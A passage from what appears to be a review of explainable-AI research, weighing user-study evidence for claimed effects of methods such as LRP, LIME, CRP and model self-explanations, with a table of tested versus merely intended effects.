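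Truss and colleagues cite research in which people picked up flawed reasoning from incorrect explanations of correct advice and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. Even a faithful explanation could have this effect, because a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning and report that reasoning accurately. Such a report would be useful to a developer but harmful to a student learning from the model.

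Truss and colleagues also cite a medical experiment in which a language model's written explanations improved diagnostic accuracy. They describe the comparison in one place as no help from a language model and in another as the model's standard output. Only a comparison with the standard output would show that the explanations added anything to the answers.

A better experiment would vary the faithfulness of the explanation as well as the correctness of the output. This is easy with the example network. One group could read that x2 lowered the score at (2, 1), and another could read an equally fluent explanation saying that x2 raised it. Both groups might report the same understanding and trust. But if the experimenter then asked what happens when x2 rises to 1.5, only the first group would have reason to predict a fall from 5 to 4.5. Researchers can rarely run this experiment with a language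 model's explanations of itself, because they would first have to know what the model computed.

### Which intended effects have evidence behind them

The table sorts claims about effects by whether user experiments support them. "Intention only" means that no experiment described above or in the account of CRP tested that effect for that method.

| Effect | Evidence from users | Intention only |
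|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | Scoring system (John-Mathews); linear model with few inputs and visible weights (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues); LRP, with a very small gain (Alqaraawi and colleagues) | Large decision trees, sparse transformers |
| Spot errors | CRP, for a fault that people already knew to look for; LRP phrases, for choosing between classifiers of abstracts but not of reviews (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni) | Deep Taylor decomposition, SpRAy, circuit tracing, sparse autoencoders |
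| Rely on outputs appropriately | None that is convincing; LRP phrases helped people accept right answers but not reject wrong ones (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni) | Deep Taylor decomposition, robustness guarantees, models' accounts of themselves |
| Make better decisions | Heatmaps for factory inspectors (Senoner and colleagues) | Shapley values for a clinician |
| Contest or correct an output | Scoring system and counterfactuals, for choosing changes to an imaginary application (John-Mathews) | Concept bottlenecks |
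| Feel satisfied | Well-chosen game scenes, but not the LRP heatmaps added to them (Huber and colleagues) | Simple explanations for patients |

The row on spotting errors omits LIME because the evidence that it helps is inconclusive. Its inventors reported that people used it to choose and improve classifiers, but Alqaraawi and colleagues note that those experiments had no group without explanations, so people might have done as well without LIME.

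LRP's entries depend heavily on how its relevance values are displayed. *GANterfactual* removed negative relevance from the LRP and LIME heatmaps for its experiment on chest X-rays because it had confused the ten people in the pilot so much. Removing negative relevance in the example network would leave the applicant at (2, 1) with a relevance of 6 for x1 and nothing for x2. The display would be simpler, but the relevance values would no longer add up to 5, and the applicant could not learn that x2 had lowered the score. Results from such heatmaps are evidence about a simplified version of LRP, and developers who need negative relevance cannot rely on those results.

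The pilot also showed that people often assume the AI reasons as they do. In the main experiment, the 118 participants, most of them without medical experience, therefore gave their own diagnosis before predicting the system's. Otherwise, a person who recognises pneumonia could seem to understand a model just because it recognises pneumonia too.

The gap between what researchers have tested and what the law requires is largest for contesting a decision. The French participants chose between prepared answers about an imaginary loan. The Court of Justice requires that an explanation enable people to dispute a real refusal, but none of these experiments followed people who used one to do so.
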